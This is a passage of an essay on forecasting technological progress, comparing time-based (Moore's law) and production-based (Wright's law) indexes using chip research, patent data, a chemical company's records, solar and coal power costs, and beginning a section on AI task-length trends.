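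Nintil suspected that Intel might have become bad at research, and recalculated the increase using only chip equipment makers and TSMC, a Taiwanese firm that manufactures chips designed by others. This excludes the cost of designing chips. The group's spending rose more than 15-fold from 1995 to 2015, or about 8-fold after adjusting for wages. Nintil takes this as support for the lower estimate by Bloom and colleagues, but that estimate was an 8-fold increase over 43 years rather than 20. Effort in this group therefore grew roughly twice as fast, at about 11% a year. The recalculation makes it unlikely that Intel alone explains the result.

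### Where the calendar trend broke down

In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Muehlhauser and Rieber compare several measures of computing up to the early 2010s. Processor clock speed stopped growing exponentially in 2004, but the number of transistors per chip kept growing exponentially because manufacturers started to put several processor cores on one chip. Computations per dollar also stayed on trend. Improvements in the cost of memory slowed below the earlier trend, both for DRAM and for SRAM, a faster type of memory.

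DRAM shows how far off a forecast based on elapsed time could be. For about 20 years, manufacturers quadrupled chip capacity every three years. From 1998, capacity doubled only every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled just once. Annual growth in log capacity thus fell from 0.46 to 0.17. Extending the original trend from 2006 would have predicted more than a sixfold increase by 2010.

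This slowdown is evidence against a constant time trend for DRAM, but it supports Wright's law only if experience also grew more slowly. If the fall in cost slowed as much as the growth in capacity, Wright's law would require the growth of experience to have dropped from 89% a year to about 27%. Muehlhauser and Rieber give no production figures to check this. If production is counted in bits, a matching slowdown would not show that production was the cause, because smaller gains in capacity per chip automatically slow the growth of production.

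Hard drives departed from the trend because floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. The price per gigabyte rose for a while and then stayed comparatively flat. Moore's law and Wright's law would both have forecast a further fall, since elapsed time and cumulative production kept increasing throughout. An index based on annual output could at least have reflected the lost factories.

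Up to 2014, growth in the transistor count fits elapsed time better than it fits a simple count of researchers, because it continued at about the same rate while research effort multiplied. Memory fits elapsed time less well. Neither record is enough to determine which index suits the chips of the 2020s. That would require figures for density, cost per transistor and research spending over the same recent years, preferably including a period when spending departed from its usual growth. If progress stayed on its old schedule through several years of flat research budgets, that would support the time index much more strongly than the decades in which progress and spending rose together.

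## Research effort instead of output: chemicals and patents

Nobody has built an AGI, so its cumulative production is zero, and Wright's law cannot forecast from a starting value of zero. People are trying to create AGI through research, which a forecaster can measure in researcher-years, spending or computation. Evidence on how technologies respond to research is therefore more relevant to a prior for AGI than evidence on how costs respond to factory output. The evidence on research is still indirect, because most of it concerns gradual improvement rather than the date on which something first works.

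Data on chips cannot show how much research matters, because research effort and progress rose together for decades. A chemical company's internal records, patent counts, and data on technologies that nobody had yet sold offer a better chance of separating the effect of research from the effects of output and elapsed time.

### Why cost followed experience at a chemical company

Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, examined 221 specialty chemicals from one Fortune 500 company. They estimated an ordinary learning curve relating unit cost to production experience. They used the company's detailed cost and research records, and accounts from its staff, to explain why costs fell faster for some products than others.

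Cost followed experience most closely for products that the company had specifically tried to improve, particularly through process research, which looks for cheaper ways to make an existing product. Sinclair and colleagues found that production experience generally neither motivated this research nor informed it.

Their explanation is that past output affects what a company expects to sell. Suppose a research project costs \$200,000 and would save \$0.50 per kilogram. The project is worth funding only if the company expects to make more than 400,000 kilograms. The company has sold a million kilograms of one chemical and expects to sell another million, so it funds the project and the production cost falls. It has sold 50,000 kilograms of another chemical and expects to sell 50,000 more, so it doesn't fund a similar project for that one. An analyst comparing the two would find that cost fell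 where cumulative output was high, even if nobody had learned anything from making either chemical.

This explanation and learning by doing predict the same costs while sales stay steady, but different costs when expected sales change. If the main customer announces it will stop buying in two years, Wright's law still implies that costs will fall as long as the plant runs, but the company no longer has a reason to pay for process research. If a government promises to buy ten million kilograms of a new chemical, research could lower its cost before the plant has produced anything. A subsidy might therefore work mainly through the promise of future sales.

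This evidence comes from one company in one industry. It may also favour research over informal learning, because a research project leaves a budget and a report, while an operator who finds a slightly better way to run a reactor may leave no record. Sinclair and colleagues conclude that the usual link between cost and experience may reflect incentives to cut costs as much as learning from production. The model named after them made poor long-range forecasts in the 2013 test, but this is not evidence against their conclusion, because the model included annual and cumulative output and no measure of research.

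### Patents and performance in 28 domains

*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) uses patents to measure effort in 28 technological domains. A domain is a set of products that perform the same function using the same body of knowledge, such as electric motors or magnetic resonance imaging. Rates of improvement vary widely between domains. A doctoral thesis by Benson (2014), one of the four researchers, also covers 28 domains and gives rates of about 36% a year for Moore's law and 3.4% a year for the energy that a battery of a given weight can store.

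The researchers tested whether performance and patenting each grew exponentially with time, and whether performance followed a power law in patents, as cost does in production under Wright's law. They judged each fit by its $r^2$, the share of the variation that the fitted line explains. The fit of performance against time had an $r^2$ above 0.7 in all 28 domains, while the fit against patents had an $r^2$ below 0.5 in nine of them.

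When all three relationships fitted well, Sahal's identity was quite accurate with patents in place of production. Domains in which patenting did not grow exponentially are the informative ones. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in an earlier working paper with the same title, report that performance in these domains still improved exponentially but that Sahal's identity gave poor estimates.

This is the strongest evidence for the time index, because it comes from cases where time and effort moved differently. Extending the calendar trend would have produced reasonably good forecasts in these cases, unlike assuming that performance would follow patenting. Benson concludes that time is the fundamental variable against which to measure performance. The working paper more cautiously recommends Moore's law for long-term change across many designs, but allows that experience curves may suit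 a single design in a single factory.

A power law in patents can also give absurd results when patenting barely grows. Suppose a technology improves by 20% a year. If patenting grows by 10% a year, the exponent is about 1.9, and a doubling of patents corresponds to a nearly fourfold improvement. If patenting grows by only 1% a year, the exponent is about 18, and a doubling of patents would have to improve performance more than 300,000-fold. A gain that large is not credible, so a power law in the domain's own patents cannot be the right explanation for such a technology.

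#### How steady the improvement was

A technology can have an $r^2$ above 0.7 even if its rate of improvement changes greatly. If the logarithm of its performance rose steadily for ten years and then stayed flat for ten, its $r^2$ against time would still be 0.80. If it improved by 22% a year for a decade and then by 5% a year for the next, its $r^2$ would be 0.92. The result for the 28 domains therefore shows that performance rose with time, but is consistent with large changes in the rate. Magee and colleagues say that even fits above 0.9 are not perfect exponentials, and recommend using them as a foundation for more complex models.

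#### What level research effort should produce

A technology could also improve exponentially without exponential growth in patenting even if research caused all of the progress. In the equation Bloom and colleagues used for chips, the growth rate is research productivity times the number of researchers, so a constant number of researchers produces exponential improvement if their productivity stays constant. Chip research became much less productive, but research in some other domains may not have.

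Suppose 1,000 people work on a technology every year and improve it by 10% a year. After 20 years they have spent 20,000 researcher-years on it. Each further year adds 1,000 researcher-years and another 10%, so counting researcher-years gives the same forecast as counting calendar years. Only a forecaster who expects equal progress from each doubling of cumulative research will predict a slowdown, because the next doubling takes another 20 years. Steady progress under constant effort is evidence against that expectation, but it does not favour calendar years over researcher-years.

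Where patenting did not grow exponentially, it may have declined or fluctuated instead of staying level. If it fell by half and stayed there for many years while performance kept improving at the old rate, that would be good evidence for forecasting by elapsed time, provided that patents measured effort properly.

### Whether patent counts measure effort

Patents contain some information about research effort. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) notes that earlier research found a significant correlation between the number of patents and spending on research and development. But patent data usually lag by more than a year, and some applicants want a patent mainly for use in lawsuits, as *A novel three-step approach to forecast firm-specific technology convergence opportunity* (2026) acknowledges.

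A patent also records an invention that somebody considered worth protecting, so years of failed research may produce no patents. This is a serious limitation for a prior on AGI, which requires counting effort that has not yet succeeded.

Even if research caused nearly all the progress in a domain, errors in the patent count could hide the relationship. Suppose true effort explains 90% of the variation in performance. If the errors in the patent count vary as much as true effort does, patents will explain only 45%, low enough to put the domain among the nine with very poor fits. The problem is worst where effort has changed little, because the errors then make up most of the variation in the count. These domains also seem to provide the best evidence for time.

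A domain's rate of improvement seems to be more closely related to the importance of its patents than to their number. Across domains, Benson found no correlation between the number of patents and the rate of improvement, but a correlation of 0.74 between that rate and the average number of citations a domain's patents received in their first three years. In *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, Benson and Magee (2015) obtained a correlation of 0.76 with a measure that combined the importance of patents with how much they drew on new knowledge. According to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017), their work also identifies the yearly growth in highly cited patents as one of the two best predictors of improvement. Raw patent counts may therefore miss the research that matters most. But citations are a doubtful measure of effort too, because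 a field that is improving quickly for any reason may attract more inventors, who then cite its patents.

Singh and colleagues repeated the comparison between the number of patents and the rate of improvement on a much larger scale. They sorted 97% of US patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 domains and estimated a rate of improvement for each. The number of patents in a domain explained only about 2% of the variation in these rates. For example, they estimate that a domain of network management software with about 65,000 patents improved by 229% a year, while a domain of enzyme methods with about 59,000 patents improved by 5.6% a year.

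The 2% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Singh and colleagues estimated the rates from patent citations, using a method that partly removes the effect of a field's size. The 20 fastest domains all involve software, where researchers have rarely measured performance over long periods, so there is little data to check the estimates against.

Comparing domains does not show how extra research would affect progress within one of them. Companies may spend heavily on medicines because medicines are valuable, even though progress is difficult. Halving the number of medical researchers could still slow that progress considerably.

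### Progress from other fields

As in the war economy, some of a domain's improvement over time may come from progress elsewhere, which its own patents do not record.

The method that Singh and colleagues used to estimate rates gives some support to this explanation. It relies on the centrality of a domain's patents, which measures how often they lie on the chains of citations connecting earlier inventions to later ones. A central patent draws on many earlier inventions and contributes to many later ones. After adjusting for the patent's age and field, the measure runs from 0 to 1. Across 30 technologies with measured performance, an earlier version of it had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate. The formula that Singh and colleagues fitted to those technologies is

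$$k = e^{6.22X - 4.97} \times \text{correction}$$

where $k$ is the estimated yearly rate of improvement and $X$ is the average centrality of the domain's patents. The correction adjusts for the fact that they fitted the formula to logarithms. An increase of 0.1 in $X$ raises the estimated rate by about 86%.

Singh and colleagues suggest that central domains may improve faster because they benefit more from advances in other technologies. A fast-improving technology may also become central because many others start to use it, so the correlation does not prove that advances elsewhere cause the improvement. Still, the correlation fits better with fields depending on each other than with each field advancing separately over time.

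They interpret the results for the 28 domains as suggesting that Moore's law is fundamental and independent of effort measures such as the number of patents. But they also say that the time trend captures improvements due to science, larger-scale production and progress in other technologies, all of which require effort from somebody. The results are therefore much better evidence that improvement is independent of a domain's own patent count than that it is independent of research in general.

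Patent data may show which technologies inventors will combine. *Uncovering multi-technology convergence patterns with hypergraphs* (2025) uses 2.6 million US patents from 1984 to 2023 to forecast these combinations. Such forecasts could help identify research from other fields that a count of one domain's patents leaves out, but they do not give a rate of improvement.

### Improvement before the first sale

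Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, studied 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly before anyone sold them. If experience means commercial production, it does not grow during these years, so Wright's law forecasts no improvement.

Funk and Magee attribute the improvements to deliberate research and development, in which researchers created new materials, changed the processes for making the device, or made its features smaller. These methods can continue to work after sales begin. Some of the improvement that forecasters attribute to production when they fit an ordinary experience curve may therefore come from research that would have continued anyway.

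The 13 cases refute the claim that commercial output is the only source of progress. They do not rule out learning by doing in a broader sense, because researchers can learn from making prototypes and test samples in the laboratory. They also do not show how much production contributes once it begins, which Funk and Magee leave to further research.

They also leave open how progress depends on the amount of research. If laboratories worked on a technology for 15 years and it improved steadily, elapsed time and total research both increased throughout.

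The 13 cases also have survivorship bias, because Funk and Magee selected technologies that had improved. A prior for AGI based on these cases would be too optimistic, since it would leave out technologies that research failed to improve.

### Curves with both output and research

An obvious response to this evidence is to put production and research in the same equation. A two-factor learning curve does this:

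$$C = B\,Z^{\omega}R^{\rho}$$

$C$ is unit cost and $Z$ is experience, as before, and $R$ is cumulative research spending. The research exponent $\rho$ gives the effect of research on unit cost when experience stays the same. If researchers could estimate both exponents reliably, a government could compare the effects of buying more of a product and funding more research on it.

The difficulty is collinearity again, now with two growing totals as well as the calendar. Suppose that cumulative research spending on the invented device has grown by 10% a year, while experience has grown by 30% and cost has fallen by 10%. These figures fit any division of the credit between production and research:

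| Source of the past fall in cost | Experience exponent | Research exponent | Fall in cost if experience doubles | Fall in cost if cumulative research doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production only | -0.40 | 0 | 24% | 0% |
| Half each | -0.20 | -0.55 | 13% | 32% |
| Research only | 0 | -1.11 | 0% | 54% |

All three rows forecast the same costs if both totals keep growing as before, but they imply different policies for a government that can afford to increase only one of them.

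Adding a time trend, to allow for progress elsewhere, makes the estimates even harder to interpret. Lafond and colleagues describe two studies of energy technologies. Papineau (2006) used data on renewable energy from several countries and found that a time trend greatly reduced the estimated effect of experience. Söderholm and Sundqvist (2007) found similarly dramatic changes in some versions of their model. When they included research spending, the time trend tended to absorb its effect, while the effect of experience stayed relatively stable. The regression therefore cannot reliably separate calendar years from researcher-years, which makes it particularly unhelpful for someone choosing between them.

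A longer record may not solve the problem in cases like the chemical company. If managers fund research on products they expect to sell, research and output will rise together because both depend on expected demand. Research also affects cost only after a delay, and old knowledge can become obsolete. An analyst has to choose the delay and the rate of obsolescence, and these choices can change the estimated exponent.

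Research can even appear to raise costs when it improves the product. Lafond and colleagues report that Dosi and others (2017) found that unit costs tended to rise with experience among Indian firms in research-intensive sectors. The costs were not adjusted for quality, so the increase may reflect research that made products better instead of cheaper. A two-factor curve fitted to such data could make research look useless or harmful.

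Even a correct two-factor curve needs forecasts of both future production and future research, and its extra constant brings the same risk of overfitting as the combined equations in the 2013 test. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) found a similar problem with a much larger set of predictors when forecasting whether the best performance in a capability would advance in a given year. In most of the 19 test years, from 2005 to 2023, a model with four measures of the capability's own past ranked the likely advances better than a model that added twenty indicators of the products on the market. When the larger model gave an advance a high probability, that probability also tended to be too high. The result shows that adding a plausible cause of progress to a model can make its forecasts worse, but it does not show that research spending would be useless in a forecast,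 because the added indicators described products and not research.

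## Solar panels and coal power: forecasts against outcomes

Researchers who run a hindcast already know how costs turned out when they choose the technologies and the method. Published forecasts are a stricter test because nobody can adjust them afterwards. Forecasts of the cost of solar power by a utility, academic researchers and panels of experts differed widely.

### Forecasts of solar electricity for 2020 and 2030

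In 2010, the Swiss utility Axpo estimated that solar electricity would cost 30 to 42 Rappen per kilowatt-hour in 2030, according to *Charge Carrier Dynamics of Methylammonium Lead-Iodide Perovskite Solar Cells* (2016). A Rappen is a hundredth of a Swiss franc and was worth roughly one US cent at the time. By 2014, Germany's feed-in tariff, the guaranteed price for electricity from rooftop panels, had fallen below 14 eurocents (about 17 Rappen), from nearly 60 eurocents ten years earlier. That was little more than half of Axpo's lowest estimate for 2030. Tariffs are not costs, and installing panels may cost more in Switzerland than in Germany, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

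Nagy and colleagues made a much lower forecast in their 2013 paper by fitting Moore's law to solar costs from 1977 to 2009. They expected electricity from home solar systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. These figures exclude energy storage. The ranges show the typical forecast error and are not confidence limits, so actual costs should fall outside them fairly often.

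Solar costs had risen shortly before the forecast, partly because materials had become more expensive, but industry experts expected the rise to be temporary. Nagy and colleagues in effect assumed the experts were right, because they started their forecast from the long-run trend line instead of the latest cost. Module prices did resume their fall. By 2014 they were below €0.50 per watt of capacity, down from €25 in 1980, an average drop of about 11% a year.

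The German tariff also provides a rough check on the early years of the 2013 forecast. If the forecast follows an exponential line through its figures for 2020 and 2030, it gives about 12 cents for 2014. The tariff was worth about 19 US cents, but the difference in sunlight could explain the gap. If a kilowatt of panels produces 950 kilowatt-hours a year in Germany and 1,500 in a sunny part of the United States, a system that produces electricity for 19 cents in Germany would produce it for about 12 cents there.

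A tariff from 2014 cannot grade the forecast for 2020, and even a cost from 2020 could do so only if it were measured in the same way. Most of the cost of solar electricity is the initial cost of the system, which analysts convert into yearly payments. With an interest rate $r$ and a lifetime of $n$ years, the yearly payment is this fraction of the initial cost:

$$\frac{r(1+r)^n}{(1+r)^n - 1}$$

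Suppose a home system costs \$3,000 per kilowatt and lasts 30 years with no maintenance. The result depends heavily on the sunlight and the interest rate:

| Yearly output per kilowatt | Interest rate | Cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 950 kWh | 5% | 20.5 cents |
| 1,500 kWh | 5% | 13.0 cents |
| 1,500 kWh | 2% | 8.9 cents |

Only the last row falls within the 2020 range of 3 to 12 cents. But the forecast was in inflation-adjusted dollars. If prices had risen by 20% since the paper's base year, the 13 cents in the second row would be 10.8 cents in base-year dollars, which is also within the range. At 5% interest and 1,500 kilowatt-hours a year, the whole system would have to cost about \$1,380 per kilowatt in base-year dollars to match the central forecast of 6 cents.

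By the mid-2010s, modules accounted for less than half the cost of a solar system, with the rest going to other costs such as installation and electrical equipment. If modules are 40% of the cost and become 11% cheaper each year while other costs stay the same, the system becomes only 4.4% cheaper in the first year, and by a smaller percentage each year after that. A forecast of solar electricity costs can therefore be much too optimistic even if it is based on an accurate forecast of module prices.

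### Module prices to 2025

Lafond and colleagues forecast the price of solar modules up to 2025 using both Moore's law and Wright's law, and the forecasts were almost identical. Log price falls by 0.1213 a year under Moore's law and 0.1209 under Wright's. After ten years, the price would be 29.7% of its starting level under Moore's law and 29.9% under Wright's.

The researchers fitted both laws to the same 41 years of data and assumed that log experience would keep growing at its past average of about 0.32 a year. Sahal's identity then makes the two forecasts nearly equal, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The growth assumption was also bold, because it means that cumulative production grows by 37% a year and reaches 24 times its starting level in a decade. Lafond and colleagues acknowledged that most experts expected slower growth, partly because solar panels produce no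 electricity at night and storage was expensive.

The forecasts also had wide ranges. The researchers' approximate formula gives a 95% range after ten years of 9% to 97% of the starting price under Wright's law and 8% to 106% under Moore's. An outcome within those ranges would be weak evidence for either law, since even a price that hardly changed would fall within or just outside them.

Knowing how many modules people would install could have improved the Wright forecast, but not necessarily. With the exponent of -0.38 that Lafond and colleagues estimated, the forecast changes like this:

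| Yearly growth of log experience | Cumulative production after ten years | Forecast price after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 24 times the starting level | 30% of the starting price |
| 0.25 | 12 times | 39% |
| 0.15 | 4.5 times | 57% |

The correction would improve the forecast if slower deployment also slowed the fall in prices. If prices still fell to 30% of their starting level or lower despite slower deployment, the correction would make the forecast worse, and Moore's law would be more accurate. Even then the evidence would be weak, because the correction from 30% to 39% changes the forecast by a factor of 1.3, while random shocks and errors in the estimated trend typically produce a ten-year error of a factor of 1.8.

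The choice of year also affects the comparison. Quartz reported that solar prices rose slightly in early 2021 because polysilicon, the purified silicon in most panels, had become much more expensive. Neither index could have predicted this, just as neither could have predicted the floods that disrupted hard drive production. A fair comparison should therefore use prices over several years, so that one shortage or glut does not decide the result.

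### Experts against simple models

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) is a broader comparison of simple statistical models with expert elicitations, which are structured surveys of specialists' estimates and their uncertainty about them. The models extrapolated past costs using either deployment, as in Wright's law, or time, as in Moore's law.

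The researchers found six energy technologies with both expert forecasts and recorded costs. They made model forecasts from various past years, using the data up to each year, and compared these and the expert forecasts with actual costs in 2019. They used four models, and no forecast extended more than ten years ahead, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an article from CMCC, a climate research institute that took part in the work.

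The range between the models' 5th and 95th percentiles contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' range did, and the models' median forecast was closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The first result may partly reflect the width of the ranges, because a wider range is more likely to contain the actual cost. In the researchers' forecasts for 2030, the models' ranges were generally wider than the experts'. The width of the ranges does not affect the comparison of medians, but that comparison covers only six technologies.

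Expert overconfidence is a more general problem. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report that reviews of past forecasts often find that the actual values fell outside the experts' ranges.

Both experts and models were also too pessimistic, with median forecasts of 2019 costs that were too high for five of the six technologies. This is suggestive, but at least five of six forecasts would be too high about 11% of the time if high and low errors were equally likely and the technologies were independent. Energy technologies also share policies and markets, so they are not fully independent. Still, *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that more recent projections have often been too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

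Meng and colleagues think that policy and other social and market forces probably changed the whole energy sector and made costs fall faster than before. That would be a problem for forecasts based on either elapsed time or cumulative production, because even Wright's law can forecast a faster fall only if the forecaster foresees that governments will buy or subsidise more of the technology. The study's main finding groups the two kinds of model together, so it supports extrapolation over expert judgement but doesn't show which index to use.

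Experts may have been cautious for social reasons. Gambhir, a researcher who has written about energy cost forecasts, told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar costs have fallen that fast. Wind experts in a later survey also had modest expectations. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that they expect these declines by 2050, which is about 2% a year over thirty years. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, wind turbines became 3.7% cheaper per year. The two rates are not quite comparable, because the cost of wind energy also depends on how much electricity a turbine produces, but the experts seem to expect progress to slow.

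Experts may be more useful for describing a technology than for guessing its price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much it must be customised for each site. Analysts then look up the learning rates of technologies with similar ratings. In a 2024 test on onshore wind, solar panels and solar plants that concentrate sunlight to make heat, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. The method is promising for technologies too new to have an experience curve. But experts in 2024 already knew that solar panels had become cheap, and this could have influenced their ratings. The method still needs to be tested on forecasts made in advance.

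### When the choice of law changes a decision

A government deciding how fast to deploy a technology can't treat the two laws as interchangeable, because its decision changes the growth of experience.

Suppose a device costs \$100, producers have made a million of them, and a government is deciding whether to order another million now or in five years. If Wright's law is true, with the exponent for solar modules, ordering now doubles cumulative production and lowers the unit cost to \$77. Waiting five years leaves the cost at \$100 if nobody else buys any. If Moore's law is true and the cost falls by 11.4% a year, waiting lowers it to \$55 even if nobody buys any. In that case, delay doesn't slow progress, although the government has to do without the devices for five years.

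*Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) studies how to divide money between two technologies when buying a technology makes it cheaper, as Wright's law predicts. In ordinary portfolio theory, buying a share does not make it a better investment, so cautious investors usually spread their money to reduce risk. Under Wright's law, an even split can be worse than concentrating on either technology, because neither gets enough investment to improve much. But concentrating is also risky, since the chosen technology may improve more slowly than expected.

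Which technology is better can depend on the total size of the market. Suppose an established technology costs \$50 per unit and never improves, while a new one costs \$100 and has an exponent of -0.38. The new one reaches \$50 when its cumulative production is 6.2 times the present level. By then buyers will have paid a lot extra for the early units, so the new technology is cheaper in total only if they still need more than about 14 times as many units as producers have already made.

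This example ignores uncertainty and interest, which both make the decision harder. Way and colleagues find that a small change in an assumption can switch the best plan from mostly one technology to mostly the other. The discount rate, which sets how much less a future saving is worth than one today, matters especially because the extra costs come before the savings. They also caution that their model leaves out progress that spreads between technologies, and that the real causal link between investment and cost is less straightforward than the model assumes.

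### The cost of a fast energy transition

Way led a later study, *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), which applied such forecasts to the world's energy system. The researchers estimated the system's future cost in three scenarios, including a rapid switch to clean energy. The rapid switch would probably save many trillions of dollars compared with continuing to rely on fossil fuels, even without counting the climate damage it would prevent.

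The result comes largely from different cost trends. According to a summary of the study, inflation-adjusted prices of coal, oil and gas have shown no lasting decline in 140 years, while solar panels, wind power and batteries have become about 10% cheaper each year. The researchers used a version of Wright's law with random shocks, so in their forecasts, building clean energy faster makes it cheaper sooner.

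The size of this benefit depends on how much of the past fall in cost was due to production, and the wartime evidence suggests that only part of it may have been. Suppose a fast transition would increase experience 16-fold by a certain date and a slow one only 4-fold. With an exponent of -0.38, the technology would be 41% cheaper under the fast transition than under the slow one. If half of the estimated exponent reflects progress that would have happened anyway, the technology would be only 23% cheaper. If all of it does, the fast transition would have no effect on the cost.

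Even if costs fall with time regardless of production, as under Moore's law, waiting would not always be cheaper. Once clean energy costs less than the fuel it replaces, each year of delay is another year of paying for the more expensive source. Waiting saves money mainly while the new technology is still the more expensive one. The estimated savings therefore depend partly on learning and partly on clean energy becoming cheaper than fossil fuels, whatever the reason.

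Costs may also stop falling. Gambhir (2021) points out that shortages of materials or physical limits on performance could prevent technologies from getting cheaper as they did before. A solar cell can't convert more than 100% of sunlight into electricity, for example, and the practical limit is much lower. The main reply is that past models overestimated the costs of renewable energy and underestimated its growth. That record is a good reason not to assume that costs will stop falling soon, but they could still stop eventually.

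A more technical objection is that forecasts based on cumulative production depend on whose production counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines electrolysers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water. It finds that reasonable assumptions about how learning spreads can lead to materially different costs, even with the same learning rate. Suppose producers have made 1,000 units of each of two designs and then make another 2,000 of the first. With a learning rate of 20% and fully shared experience, total production doubles and both designes become 20% cheaper. If each design learns only from its own production, the first becomes 30% cheaper and the second gets no cheaper. A single global experience curve assumes that all producers learn from each other, so it may overstate how much building one kind of machine lowers the cost of another.

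*Computational “time machine” shows solar and wind on track for 2°C target*, an article from Chalmers, a Swedish university, describes a model that predicts global growth from the early experience of individual countries. Its central projection is that solar will supply about 21% of the world's electricity in 2050, with a range of 15% to 29%. Governments have pledged to triple renewable capacity by 2030, but the model puts that near the 95th percentile, so it would require growth that countries have rarely achieved. This suggests that the full savings from a rapid transition may be out of reach, but it does not refute the claim that such a transition would save money, because that claim assumes rapid deployment. Past forecasts have underestimated renewable growth, which is a reason to treat this projection with caution too.

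### Coal power, where both indexes failed

*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) reconstructs the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006. The cost fell 90% between 1902 and 1970, from about 30 cents per kilowatt-hour to about 3 cents in 2006 money. It then rose 57%, to nearly 5 cents by 2006.

The cost of electricity from coal fell by an average of about 3.3% a year from 1902 to 1970. A forecaster who extended that rate from 1970 would have expected a cost of about 0.9 cents in 2006, less than a fifth of the actual cost. A forecaster using Wright's law would also have wrongly predicted a continued fall, because the industry gained experience as it kept building plants and generating electricity.

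McNerney and colleagues used a physical formula to work out why costs changed. In a simplified version, the cost of a kilowatt-hour is

$$\text{maintenance} + \frac{\text{price of delivered coal}}{\text{energy content} \times \text{efficiency}} + \frac{\text{yearly payment for the plant}}{\text{yearly output}}$$

Efficiency is the share of the coal's energy that the plant converts into electricity, and maintenance includes the other costs of running the plant. The researchers then estimated how much each part contributed to the change in total cost, in cents per kilowatt-hour:

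| Source of the change | 1902–1970 | 1970–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | -15.0 | 0.0 |
| Fuller use of plants | -7.0 | -0.1 |
| Construction cost | -3.4 | +1.5 |
| Operation and maintenance | -2.9 | +0.2 |
| Price of coal at the mine | +0.7 | -0.1 |
| Transport, energy content and interest | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Total | -27.2 | +1.8 |

The maintenance figures before 1938 are estimates based on fuel costs, but the largest contributions do not depend on them. More than three-quarters of the early fall came from improvements that could not continue indefinitely. Average efficiency rose from below 3% in the earliest plants to about 33% by the 1960s and then stopped improving. Another tenfold increase would require plants to produce more energy than the coal contains. The share of the year that plants ran also rose, but it cannot exceed 100%.

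Construction costs roughly doubled between 1970 and 1987, causing most of the later increase. New laws required plants to control pollution, and an earlier study cited by McNerney and colleagues estimated that sulphur-removal equipment added about 15% to the cost of a plant. Construction also took longer, and interest rates rose. Much of the increase remains unexplained. Because some of the increase paid for cleaner air, which cost per kilowatt-hour does not measure, the figures overstate how much the technology worsened.

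Coal plant construction costs were roughly level from the late 1980s to 2006. Few plants were built in that period, so when costs are plotted against the number or total capacity of plants built, the newest plants appear right next to those of the 1980s. McNerney and colleagues consider this consistent with cost depending more on experience than on time. But costs had doubled during the preceding years while experience grew, so an experience curve explains the plateau much better than the earlier rise.

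#### Why fuel prices limit the fall in cost

The price of coal explains little of the net change in the cost of coal-fired electricity between 1970 and 2006, but it caused large swings along the way. Between 1968 and 1978, coal prices alone raised that cost by 64%. An oil embargo had made competing fuels more expensive, and buyers expected a miners' strike.

Over the whole record, coal prices showed no clear trend. McNerney and colleagues suggest that this is because people can trade and store coal. If everyone knew its price would double in three years, traders would buy coal now and store it, raising the price immediately. Predictable changes therefore tend to disappear, leaving a random walk, in which each year's price is the previous year's plus an unpredictable change. Nobody can store the knowledge of how to build a better turbine and profit in the same way from the turbine's falling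 price.

The researchers tested this with the equation

$$p_t = \gamma\,p_{t-1} + \mu + \varepsilon_t$$

where $p_t$ is the log price of coal in year $t$, $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock and $\mu$ is a constant. A random walk has $\gamma = 1$. They estimated $\gamma$ at 0.956, with an error of 0.053, so they could not reject a random walk. The data are also consistent with prices slowly returning to an average, since at a $\gamma$ of 0.956 half of a shock fades in about 15 years. In either case there is no steady decline to extrapolate.

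The cost of coal power therefore cannot fall below the cost of its fuel, which varies with the price of coal. Suppose electricity costs 5 cents, half of it for fuel, and the other half falls by 10% a year. The total would be 3.4 cents after ten years and 2.8 cents after twenty, but it could not fall below 2.5 cents unless coal became cheaper or plants became more efficient. Raising efficiency from 33% to 43% would cut fuel costs by only 23%. A forecaster who applied either Moore's law or Wright's law to the total cost would miss this slowdown, but separate forecasts for the fuel and the plant would show it.

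Solar panels need no fuel, so this cost floor does not apply to them. They do contain traded materials such as metals and silicon, and more expensive silicon raised the cost of solar cells in 2005 and 2006. But McNerney and colleagues note that most of the cost of silicon comes from processing it, which manufacturers can learn to do more cheaply. Coal therefore shows that we can't assume every energy source will follow a smooth curve, but it is a poor guide to how far solar costs will fall.

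## AI systems: progress against date and against compute

Forecasts of solar costs take a decade to check, but AI has progressed so quickly that forecasters can already check trends from early 2025. Someone who extrapolated those trends by date alone would have predicted rapid progress, but less than actually occurred. The obvious alternative to the date is compute, the number of calculations used to develop a model. Forecasts based on compute are harder to test because the companies with the best models rarely disclose how much they use.

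### Time horizons and the seven-month doubling

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. They ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

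$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

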